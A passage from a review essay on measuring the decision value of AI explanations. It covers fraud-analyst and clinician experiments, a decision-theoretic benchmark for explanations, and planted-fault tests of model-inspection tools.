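Suppose an analyst reviews ten transactions of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 8 × $100 × 4 = $3,200, counting the customers' future business. If her only mistake is to reject one honest customer, the merchant loses $80, a regret of 80 ÷ 3,200 = 2.5%. If she instead approves one fraud, the merchant loses $300, a regret of about 9.4%. Her accuracy is 90% in both cases. Rejecting three honest customers would lower her accuracy to 70% but still cost the merchant less than approving one fraud.

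Amarasinghe and colleagues print α as −3, presumably because a missed fraud brings a negative return. Their formula adds up losses, so α should be 3; with −3, every missed fraud would lower the regret. The published results also fit α = 3. If all transactions were worth the same, the error rates in the score-only arm would give a regret of 9.1%, close to the 8.9% they reported.

Under these payoffs, missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as rejecting a legitimate sale of the same value. If the analyst has to choose between approving and rejecting, she should therefore reject any transaction with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent. To maximise accuracy, she would instead reject only those with more than a 50% chance. An explanation that persuaded her to approve more of the doubtful transactions could therefore raise her accuracy but lose the merchant money.

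The team assumed that the senior analyst always decides escalated transactions correctly, so escalating a transaction adds no regret but adds ten minutes to the decision time. An analyst who escalated everything would have zero regret but would be very slow. The team reported regret and time separately and did not put a price on the analysts' time, so the criterion could not rank a method that improved one measure but worsened the other.

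### The second experiment

The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven arms, at the true fraud rate of 15% and with the option to escalate. After each decision they rated their confidence and the quality of the information, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

| Information shown | Percent Dollar Regret | Mean seconds | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
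| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy significantly, by 5.6 percentage points, but lowered regret by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. With the score, the analysts rejected fewer honest customers and caught about the same share of frauds, so the mistakes they avoided were the less costly kind. The two measures diverged most clearly for LIME, which had the highest accuracy of any arm and also the highest regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from that of the other arms.

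Accuracy would also have made the analysts look useless, because no arm reached the 85% that anyone could get by approving every transaction. But approving everything would have produced a regret of about 13% if frauds and legitimate sales were worth the same on average, so measured by regret, the analysts did save the merchant money.

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster per transaction. About 22 of those seconds, on average, came from a fall of 3.7 percentage points in the escalation rate, because each escalation carried a ten-minute penalty. Without the option to escalate, the experiment would not have measured most of the time the score saved.

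Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy, frauds caught or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, while the 6-second delay with LIME was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the lists gave the analysts more to read without telling them anything new, because the model picks up the same signals that an experienced analyst would. Researchers can estimate separately whether an explanation contains information that its user lacks, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does for other tasks.

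The analysts still felt better informed. They were sure of their decision for 12% of transactions with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME, which gave them the most confidence, also had the highest regret. Analysts escalate when they are unsure, but their greater confidence did not lead them to escalate less often.

The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. With random features, regret was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone. The analysts noticed something was wrong, because they rated the quality of the information lower than in any other arm, even the data-only arm, although they had all the same data. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people were about equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations. The fraud analysts could tell the two apart, but this made no detectable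 difference to their decisions.

The interviews help to explain this. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they did not make sense and worked faster as a result. Another read them carefully and checked them against the data, which takes time and might not happen in live work. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and how the highlighted features related to their team's earlier decisions. They also suggested that the screen could bring the important details together so that they would not have to scroll, and a page rearranged in this way might be a better explanation for this job.

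### What the two experiments show together

A manager who read only the first study might hide the score from analysts, or add explanations to offset the harm the score did. The second study modelled the job more closely, which changed the practical advice. After reading it, she would show the score and leave out the explanations.

The analysts must have behaved differently in the second experiment, because the change in payoffs does not explain the reversal. Both teams reported accuracy, and the score lowered it in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Rescoring the first experiment's error rates with Percent Dollar Regret, at a fraud rate of 15% and assuming equal transaction values, gives a regret of about 11.6% with data only, 13.8% with the score and 11.5% with SHAP, so the score still looks harmful. The different fraud rate is a plausible cause of the change in behaviour,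 but the second team also added the option to escalate and enlarged the samples, and the analysts had been through a similar experiment before. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Chance may also have contributed, since the harm in the first experiment was significant only at the lenient threshold.

The two studies conflict less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest in the second. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. The second experiment added a realistic test, in which the apparent gain disappeared, and evidence that explanations made reviews take longer.

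The order of the arms affects how far to trust each result. The analysts worked first with data only, then with the score, then with SHAP and the other explanations, and they saw the placebos last. If they became faster with practice, some of the time saved in the score arm was due to experience. The finding that explanations slowed them is more reliable, because they were slower despite having had more practice. The comparison with placebos is weaker. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they saw the placebos, which would make useless lists look as harmless as real ones.

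The study included all three analysts available for this work at the partner organisation, but its results are weak evidence about analysts elsewhere. Because there were too few analysts to assign to separate arms, the researchers randomly assigned transactions instead. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so a drop in the share caught from 49% to 38% could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not rule out the possibility that explanations moderately increase or reduce losses.

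The payoffs are also open to dispute. The team set them after collecting the data, partly from the analysts' opinions, and the analysts said their priorities change with the client and the season. The team therefore recalculated the regret with many other payoffs. These ranged from making a missed fraud less costly than a rejected legitimate sale of the same value to making it 20 times as costly. No combination produced a significant difference between the arms, so the lack of a detectable benefit does not depend on the exact payoffs. A merchant choosing between tools with real differences would still need accurate payoffs.

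Both studies also concern one merchant and one type of explanation, a list of six influential features. Unlike in their normal work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions. With feedback, they might have learned to use the lists better.

### Recent studies with clinicians

Most of the recent experiments with experts covered here come from medicine. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises clinical evidence that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, still calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation.

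Two recent experiments include that comparison. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues worked with professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings (*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, 2025), and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues worked with radiologists (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026).

| Part | Kraft and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
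|---|---|---|
| Users | 8 professional sleep scorers | 101 US radiologists |
| Decision | Mark each brief disturbance of sleep in about three hours of a recording | Write a diagnosis for each of 20 cases |
| Data | Four patients' recordings from a sleep clinic | Published cases from a medical journal, without those judged too easy or too hard |
| Payoffs | None; agreement with experts' marks | None; share of correct diagnoses |
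| Time | Measured as an outcome | Recorded, but not a main outcome |
| Comparison arms | No AI, AI marks only, AI marks with explanations | No AI, diagnosis only, five possible diagnoses, step-by-step explanation |
| Placebo | None | None |

The sleep scorers used the AI either from the start or to check a recording they had already scored by hand. The explanations showed which signals had influenced each mark, and came with a display of the model's confidence. Kraft and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of real disturbances that a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct. They divided each scorer's F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. When scorers used the AI as a check, explanations improved this ratio by about 30%. When they used it from the start, the improvement was not significant.

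The 30% is probably too high, because everyone in a given condition scored the same single recording. In the checking condition, the scorers' average F1 was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. The AI's own F1 was 0.66 on the recording scored with explanations and 0.75 on the other. About half of the reported gain comes from dividing the scorers' F1 by the AI's, which was lower on the recording with explanations. The other half may reflect the explanations, but it could also mean that one patient was easier to score. When scorers had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54 against 0.58) and looked better only after the division.

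Some of the benefit in the sleep study may come from the confidence display, because scorers without explanations saw the AI's marks but not its confidence. Scorers rated the display as one of the two most helpful elements. In the fraud study, by contrast, analysts saw the AI's score in every arm except the data-only one.

Kraft and colleagues also show that a criterion depends on who defines the right answer. The retailer had labels for which transactions were fraudulent, but sleep scorers often disagree about what counts as a disturbance, and their agreement in this study was barely above chance. When scorers used the AI as a check, they improved from 0.42 to 0.56 against the clinic's original marks, which the AI had learned from, but did not improve against a consensus of the participants and the clinic's original scorer. The AI had pulled them towards one clinic's way of scoring. Clinicians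 mostly rely on the number of disturbances per hour, and explanations did not significantly improve total counts.

Sessions took about twice as long with explanations. When scorers used the AI as a check, the median was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. The study required participants to engage with the explanations, so experienced users might lose less time. Scorers still liked the explanations, rating the explained AI 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the unexplained one 7.4. One scorer said the work went much faster with explanations, but it took that scorer about twice as long when using the AI as a check. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, however, explanations did not significantly slow clinicians estimating the age of a fetus, who took 17.2 seconds without them and 19.6 seconds with them.

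Spitzer and colleagues had enough participants to assign people to conditions at random. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026, diagnosed correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. They also did so 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the model's diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications did not significantly improve accuracy over having no AI.

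However, asking the model to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate (80%, compared with 75% for the diagnosis-only version), so the radiologists may have done better partly because they received better advice. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained in a statistical analysis that controlled for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every condition or wrong in every condition, though this also left fewer cases.

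Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists to spot the model's errors, but the evidence is clear only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw that list followed the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong. Those who saw step-by-step explanations followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, and those who saw the diagnosis alone followed 25% to 31%, so the explanations were no better than a bare diagnosis at preventing this kind of mistake. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the quality of the advice, an experiment would have to give both groups the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only one.

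Results from other specialties are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations, a significant gain. Explanations improved accuracy for 34 dermatologists, reduced it for 20 and made no difference for 22. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They found the AI support, which included heatmaps for one group, useful, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

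Few of these studies define success in terms of what a decision is worth. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes a little closer than most. It counts a clinician's insulin dose as acceptable if it changes in the same direction as an expert panel's dose and is within 20% of it, which at least separates small errors from large ones. The melanoma study uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas a dermatologist detects and the share of harmless lesions she correctly clears. A five-point gain in either share raises the result equally, although a missed melanoma can kill the patient and a false alarm may mean an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital could not tell from the 2.8-point gain how much harm the explanations would prevent, because that depends on which errors the dermatologists avoided.

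## How much an explanation could help, and how much it does

When a user study finds no clear benefit from explanations, as both fraud experiments did, the explanations may be poor, the users may be ignoring good ones, or the task may leave no room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025; revised version at ICML 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose a way to tell these possibilities apart. They calculate how well the best possible decision-maker could do with the information in each case, and compare real users' performance with that figure.

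### The best possible decision

Guo and colleagues describe a task as a decision problem with four parts:

- The state is the fact that determines how well a decision turns out, such as whether a patient has a disease. Nobody knows it for certain at the time.
- The action is what the user chooses, such as whether to order a biopsy.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state.
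- The signal is everything the user sees before choosing, usually the features of the case, the model's prediction and the explanation.

They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score is the benchmark. The baseline is what she would score without any signal, when she has to choose the same action for every case. Writing V for the signal, a for the action, s for the state and u for the utility:

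R(V) = average over all signals v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) given v)]

R(none) = max over a of E(u(a, s))

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to biopsy a patient. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between. Suppose that amount is 0.5, and the doctor can use patients' records to sort them into two groups of equal size. In the first group 70% have the disease, and in the second 10% do.

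| Who gets a biopsy | Score in first group | Score in second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Everybody | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| The first group | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Half of the first group | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Whether to order a biopsy depends only on how much it would raise or lower the score for each patient. Leaving a sick patient undiagnosed scores the same as sparing a healthy one, which may look wrong but doesn't affect this comparison. Here a biopsy raises the score by 0.5 for a sick patient and lowers it by 0.5 for a healthy one, so the doctor should order it whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

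Without the records, the ideal reasoner would biopsy nobody and score 0.5. With them, she would biopsy the first group and score 0.6. Guo and colleagues call the difference the theoretic value of explanation:

theoretic value = R(features) − R(none) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

A real doctor might biopsy half of the first group, without being able to tell which of them are ill, and none of the second. She would score 0.55, so an explanation based on the same records could add at most 0.05. If a trial found a gain of 0.04, that would be four fifths of what was possible, though a reader might dismiss it as tiny.

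### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

The formula for the theoretic value includes the features of the case but leaves out the explanation, because of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other signal alone, perhaps with added randomness, without knowing the state. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out, Blackwell proved that an ideal decision-maker never does better with the garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision. This direction of the theorem holds because anyone who has the original can produce the garbled version herself, so she has every option that the garbled version would give her.

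Most explanation methods compute their output from the features of a case and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could run the same computation, so the explanation cannot improve her decisions:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The result still holds for LIME, because its random samples contain no information about the patient. The prediction gives her no new information either, because the model computed it from the features. If a SHAP list attributes a patient's high risk to the feature that marks the first group, she learns nothing new, because she already knew that 70% of patients in that group are ill.

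The benchmark therefore depends on the task, not the explanation method, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. Replacing a heatmap with a counterfactual doesn't change it. The calculation can therefore show that a task is a poor place to test explanations, but not which explanation to use. The result also doesn't cover explanations that draw on information outside the record, such as an old test result from another hospital.

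Real doctors can still benefit from an explanation because, unlike the ideal reasoner, they don't know exactly how the features relate to the disease. The hospital built a model to find that out. Guo and colleagues describe two ways people fall short of the ideal reasoner. "Misinformed" people get a noisy version of what the features imply. Our doctor may overlook the sign that marks the first group in half of its patients, and an explanation that highlights it would help. "Misoptimizing" people know the odds but do not always choose the best action. The doctor may know that a patient has a 70% chance of disease and still hesitate, and an explanation might help her judge whether to trust the model's advice.

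Both doctors score 0.55, so their decisions alone would not show which problem an explanation has to solve. Hullman suggests also asking people for their probability estimates. A doctor who says 10% for a patient in the first group has missed the information, while one who says 70% and orders no biopsy has failed to act on it.

A person who knows nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes are related has no grounds for judging either the prediction or the explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that she can benefit only if the explanation gives her direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

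### What people already know

The theoretic value ignores what users know without help. For this, Guo and colleagues define a second quantity, the human-complementary value. It is the gain to an ideal reasoner from seeing the features when she already has people's own judgements:

human-complementary value = R(human judgements, features) − R(human judgements)

In the biopsy example, suppose the ideal reasoner sees only the doctor's decisions. A patient the doctor chose to biopsy has a 70% chance of disease, and a patient she left alone has a 30% chance. The reasoner's best strategy is to follow her decisions, which scores 0.55. If the reasoner also saw the records, it would score 0.6, so the human-complementary value is 0.05.

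The 2025 version of the paper estimates both quantities for house prices. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material was worth 24.2% in mean absolute percentage error to an ideal reasoner. If she already had people's price estimates, the same features were worth only 9%, because the estimates already contained much of what the features could reveal.

In other tasks, people leave most of the information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a task in which the useful cues included a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, which left a lot of room for an explanation to help.

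The third quantity, the behavioural value, is the only one that requires an experiment with the explanation:

behavioural value = users' average utility with the explanation − their average utility without it

The fraud experiments measured this quantity by comparing explanations with a prediction-only arm. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the other two first, and running an experiment only if both are large enough to make a benefit plausible. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that their explanations gave the analysts no new information. The researchers could have tested whether the analysts had missed anything in the data by comparing what an ideal reasoner could do with the analysts' decisions alone and with those decisions plus the transaction data.

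People may still be able to improve when the human-complementary value is low, because it measures the information their decisions lack, and they can also do badly by misusing information they have. Imagine a doctor who confuses the two groups and biopsies only the second. She scores 0.3, but an ideal reasoner could infer each patient's group from her decisions, reverse those decisions, and score 0.6 without the records. The human-complementary value is zero, yet an explanation that corrected the confusion would raise her score by 0.3. That gain exceeds the theoretic value of 0.1 because she started below the baseline.

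### Two experiments revisited

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments, with accuracy as the utility. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people recruited online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. They used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, with about 100 participants in each condition. They also tested people on questions from a law school admission exam.

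| Accuracy | Hotel reviews: genuine or fake? | Beer reviews: positive or negative? |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 51.1% | 82% |
| AI alone | 87.0% | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer | 61.9% | 89% (with the AI's confidence) |
| People with the answer and highlighted words | 72.5% | 88% (with the AI's confidence) |

For the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues put the behavioural value at 0.10 for heatmaps that shade the most influential words, 0.08 for examples of similar reviews, and 0.07 for heatmaps that shade words at random. People who saw the AI's answers without explanations had plenty of room to improve. If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right 87% of the time, 25 percentage points more often than they were.

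The random heatmaps work like the placebos in the fraud study, and they account for about 0.07 of the 0.10, so most of the benefit did not depend on which words were shaded. Lai and Tan's figures suggest that the heatmaps raised accuracy mainly by getting people to follow an AI that was much better than they were. People with real heatmaps agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews. If they had accepted that share of its answers at random and reversed the rest, they would have been right 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). They were right 72.5% of the time, so there is little sign that they had learned which answers to reject.

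A single sentence about the AI's accuracy can also improve people's decisions. When Lai and Tan left out the explanations and told participants that the AI was about 87% accurate, the participants' accuracy rose to 74.6%. Even falsely telling them it was 50% accurate made them significantly more accurate than telling them nothing about its accuracy. A behavioural value of 0.10 means that people made better decisions, but it is not evidence that they understood the model better.

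For the beer and book reviews, the behavioural value was about zero. Guo and colleagues argue that this was foreseeable, because the explanations' human-complementary value was also close to zero. An ideal reasoner who had people's judgements would have gained almost nothing from the highlights alone, without the rest of the review. This does not mean that people had already extracted everything from the full text. Bansal and colleagues had chosen unambiguous reviews, so a perfect reader would presumably have beaten the 89% that people reached with the AI's answer and confidence.

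Guo and colleagues also made this calculation after the results were public. A stronger test would be to calculate the human-complementary value for several tasks before running the experiments, then check whether explanations help more on the tasks where that value is high.

### Checking an answer or just accepting it

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue instead that an explanation is useful to a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through, the user can trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than solving the maze, so she can catch the AI's mistakes and solve those mazes herself.

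Verification is a matter of degree. Drawing 90% of the path would still save the user most of the work. An explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it, since a path that crosses a wall is a bad path but doesn't show that the maze has no solution. The explanation needed for verification also depends on the question. If the user has to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that a single path would not help her much, because she couldn't compare it with the others, but that showing her the shortest path to each exit would help.

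The same kind of explanation can therefore be useful for one question and useless for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check an AI's answer about where Einstein was born. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. Fok and Weld think most feature attributions have the same problem. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, since an explanation can misdescribe how the AI found the answer and still let the user check it.

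Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, including the first fraud study. They look for "complementary performance", where people with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone. People achieved it with all five explanations that Fok and Weld classify as verifiable. People did not achieve it with 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three cases they also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and they could easily have classified a borderline case differently.

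Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without verifying anything, if it leads people to make better use of the information they have. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as help. In the hotel experiment, heatmaps raised people's accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%, which Guo and colleagues count as a positive behavioural value. Fok and Weld list the same experiment as a failure, because the AI alone scored 87%. The improvement is worth having if the law requires a person to make the decision, but an organisation that is free to automate would get more accurate decisions from the AI alone.

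The two sides are also closer than the reply suggests. Guo and colleagues take verifiability to mean that an explanation contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. But the path through a maze adds no information to the maze itself, so it is a garbling too, and an ideal reasoner would have no use for it. It helps people because they cannot search a maze instantly. Verification is thus one way an explanation can help an imperfect reasoner, and the two sides disagree about whether the other ways help much.

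The two review experiments suggest that explanations can help, but only under certain conditions. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly make people accept the AI's answer. This effect helps when the AI is much better than its users, as with the hotel reviews, but helps little or not at all when they are about equally good. A verifiable explanation can help in either case, because people can use it to reject wrong answers. A developer who finds a positive behavioural value should therefore look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. If the explanation made people less accurate on those, its benefit depends on the AI remaining more accurate than its users.

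Verifiable explanations can also fail to help when people don't need them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge whether a language model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size, but the working did not help much, even though people can check mathematical reasoning step by step.

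The same team tried to make justifications more useful, with language models as the judges. At least for these judges, adding information from elsewhere helped, either from a fact-check or from comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem. Rewriting the style did not help, and neither did adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence.

Help with verification may also save time without improving accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked more efficiently, and were no less accurate, when they also saw retrieved passages or an explanation from a language model. The explanations also made them rely on the AI more. A utility that counts only correct decisions would leave out the time saved, which may be the main benefit for someone who checks answers all day.

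### What the calculation needs

The method depends on the utility. The 2025 version of the biopsy example scores a biopsy as 0 if it finds the disease, a biopsy on a healthy patient as −100, and no biopsy as −10. With these scores, a doctor should order a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 90%. Neither of our two groups has a risk that high, so the theoretic value falls from 0.1 to zero, although the patients and their records are the same.

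When evaluators are unsure about the utility, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value at every possible threshold between the two actions and reporting the lowest. In the biopsy example the lowest is zero, because the doctor would make the same choice for both groups at any threshold below 10% or above 70%. The test is therefore very strict unless someone first rules out unrealistic thresholds.

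Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 analysed the answers with the same scoring rule used to reward participants. If researchers score participants using penalties they never disclosed, falling short of the benchmark may only show that the participants were pursuing a different goal.

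The second fraud study has this problem, because Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the payoffs after the analysts had made their decisions. Comparing the arms is still valid because the analysts had the same incomplete instructions in every arm. But it would be unfair to compare their losses with those of an ideal reasoner who knew the payoffs.

Calculating the benchmark is also difficult when each case is unique. No two chest X-rays are identical, so an ideal reasoner who learned from a set of labelled X-rays would memorise the diagnosis for each one and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into clusters and treating each cluster as a single signal. They choose the number of clusters that gives the highest benchmark, as long as the ideal reasoner scores almost as well on data held back for testing.

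Clustering discards information, so a person who sees the original X-ray may do better than the supposed maximum. Guo and colleagues therefore say that user studies should show people the clustered information too. Their own reanalyses could not meet this condition because the participants had read the full reviews years earlier, so people could in principle exceed the estimated benchmarks for those experiments. The estimate for the sentiment task is also based on few texts, since the original experiment used only 50 reviews of each kind.

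People may also know things that are not in the data. Suppose our doctor can feel a lump that nobody records. Half of the patients in the first group have the lump, and 95% of them have the disease, compared with 45% of those without the lump. She biopsies only the patients with the lump. Her decisions look the same as before (half of the first group and none of the second), but she now scores 0.6125, above the benchmark of 0.6. An explanation that persuaded her to biopsy the rest of the first group would make her decisions worse.

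The human-complementary value is correctly zero in this case, because her decisions already reveal who has the lump and the records add nothing useful to them. This works only if people's decisions reflect their private knowledge, which Guo and colleagues assume. A doctor who noticed the lump but was unsure what it meant might not act on it.

Some purposes of an explanation are hard to express as a utility. Guo and colleagues define one for helping a rejected loan applicant find changes that would get her approved. They score her by how far the model's output for the changed application is from the output she needs. Contesting the decision is harder to score. The experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority paid people for challenging decisions that were wrong, which is possible only if someone knows which ones were. An applicant who thinks the bank should not consider her postcode at all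 disagrees with the utility itself.

A legal duty to give true reasons creates a similar difficulty, because a misleading notice would pass a criterion based on average utility if it helped more people than it harmed. A lender can require every notice to be truthful and then use a utility to choose among the truthful ones.

Readers raised related objections under Hullman's blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* One imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student will regret majoring in physics because the department mistreats women. If the adviser gives the reason, some students may enrol out of indignation and regret it more often, but the reader thought they should still hear it. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem leaves out something people care about. Another reader pointed out that radiologists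 who are responsible for their decisions may refuse to use a system they cannot question. Doctors' willingness to use the AI is easier to measure, since a trial could let them choose whether to use it and count how often they don't.

### A trial audit of language models

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on a tool for inspecting language models. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random to write a continuation. An auditor saw the comment and the continuation and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic text. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing would average about 0.5. In some conditions, the auditor also saw one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description.

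No people took part. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, wrote the descriptions and also played the auditor, so any gain from the features is evidence about how Qwen3-14B uses its own descriptions. A model standing in for people can give very different results. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, language models that judged the maths answers without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working, while the students did not improve.

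The comparison is also weakened because Guo and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it was a "model security analyst" only in the prompt that included the features. That instruction could account for part of any difference between the two conditions. Using the same wording in both prompts would rule this out.

The garbling result also needs care in an audit. A doctor's explanation comes from a record and a prediction that she can see, but an auditor who sees only a comment and its continuation cannot see the model's internal activity. If the explanation's features come from that activity, they may reveal which model wrote the text even when the text does not. Even an ideal auditor could then gain from the explanation, so a benchmark calculated from the text alone would underestimate how much the explanation could help.

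## Task criteria for tools that inspect models

A fraud analyst uses a model to judge transactions, but a developer or auditor judges the model itself, looking for faults such as a bias, a shortcut or a hidden aim. Success at this task is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, whereas the retailer in the fraud studies had labels for which transactions were fraudulent. Other people may be unable to confirm a fault that an auditor reports, and if the auditor reports none, there may have been none to find.

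Researchers usually get round this by planting a fault. They train a model to have a particular flaw, hand it to an investigator who doesn't know what the flaw is, and check whether she finds it. To test a tool, they compare investigators who have it with investigators who don't:

uplift = share of planted faults found with the tool − share found without it

This is the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues define, with finding a fault as the benefit. Investigators without the tool can usually still question the model, so they serve the same purpose as the prediction-only arm.

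### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier then told the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Heatmaps from most of the attribution methods they tried correctly highlighted the background.

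The heatmaps were less useful to people. In a test, 54 participants played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both a sound model and a model with a planted shortcut. With two other methods, the median was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the shortcut model, but some participants still recommended the shortcut model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly than the shortcut model, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

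Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user has no reason to suspect. One of their models estimated age from hand X-rays and relied on a hospital tag the team had added to younger children's images. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same kind of scale. The team randomly assigned them to two groups and warned one group about possible shortcuts.

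| Median rating (5 = definitely recommend) | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. This helped somewhat, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. The faulty model's median rating was below 3 only among people who had a warning and saw concept scores, which show how strongly the output depends on concepts the user has chosen.

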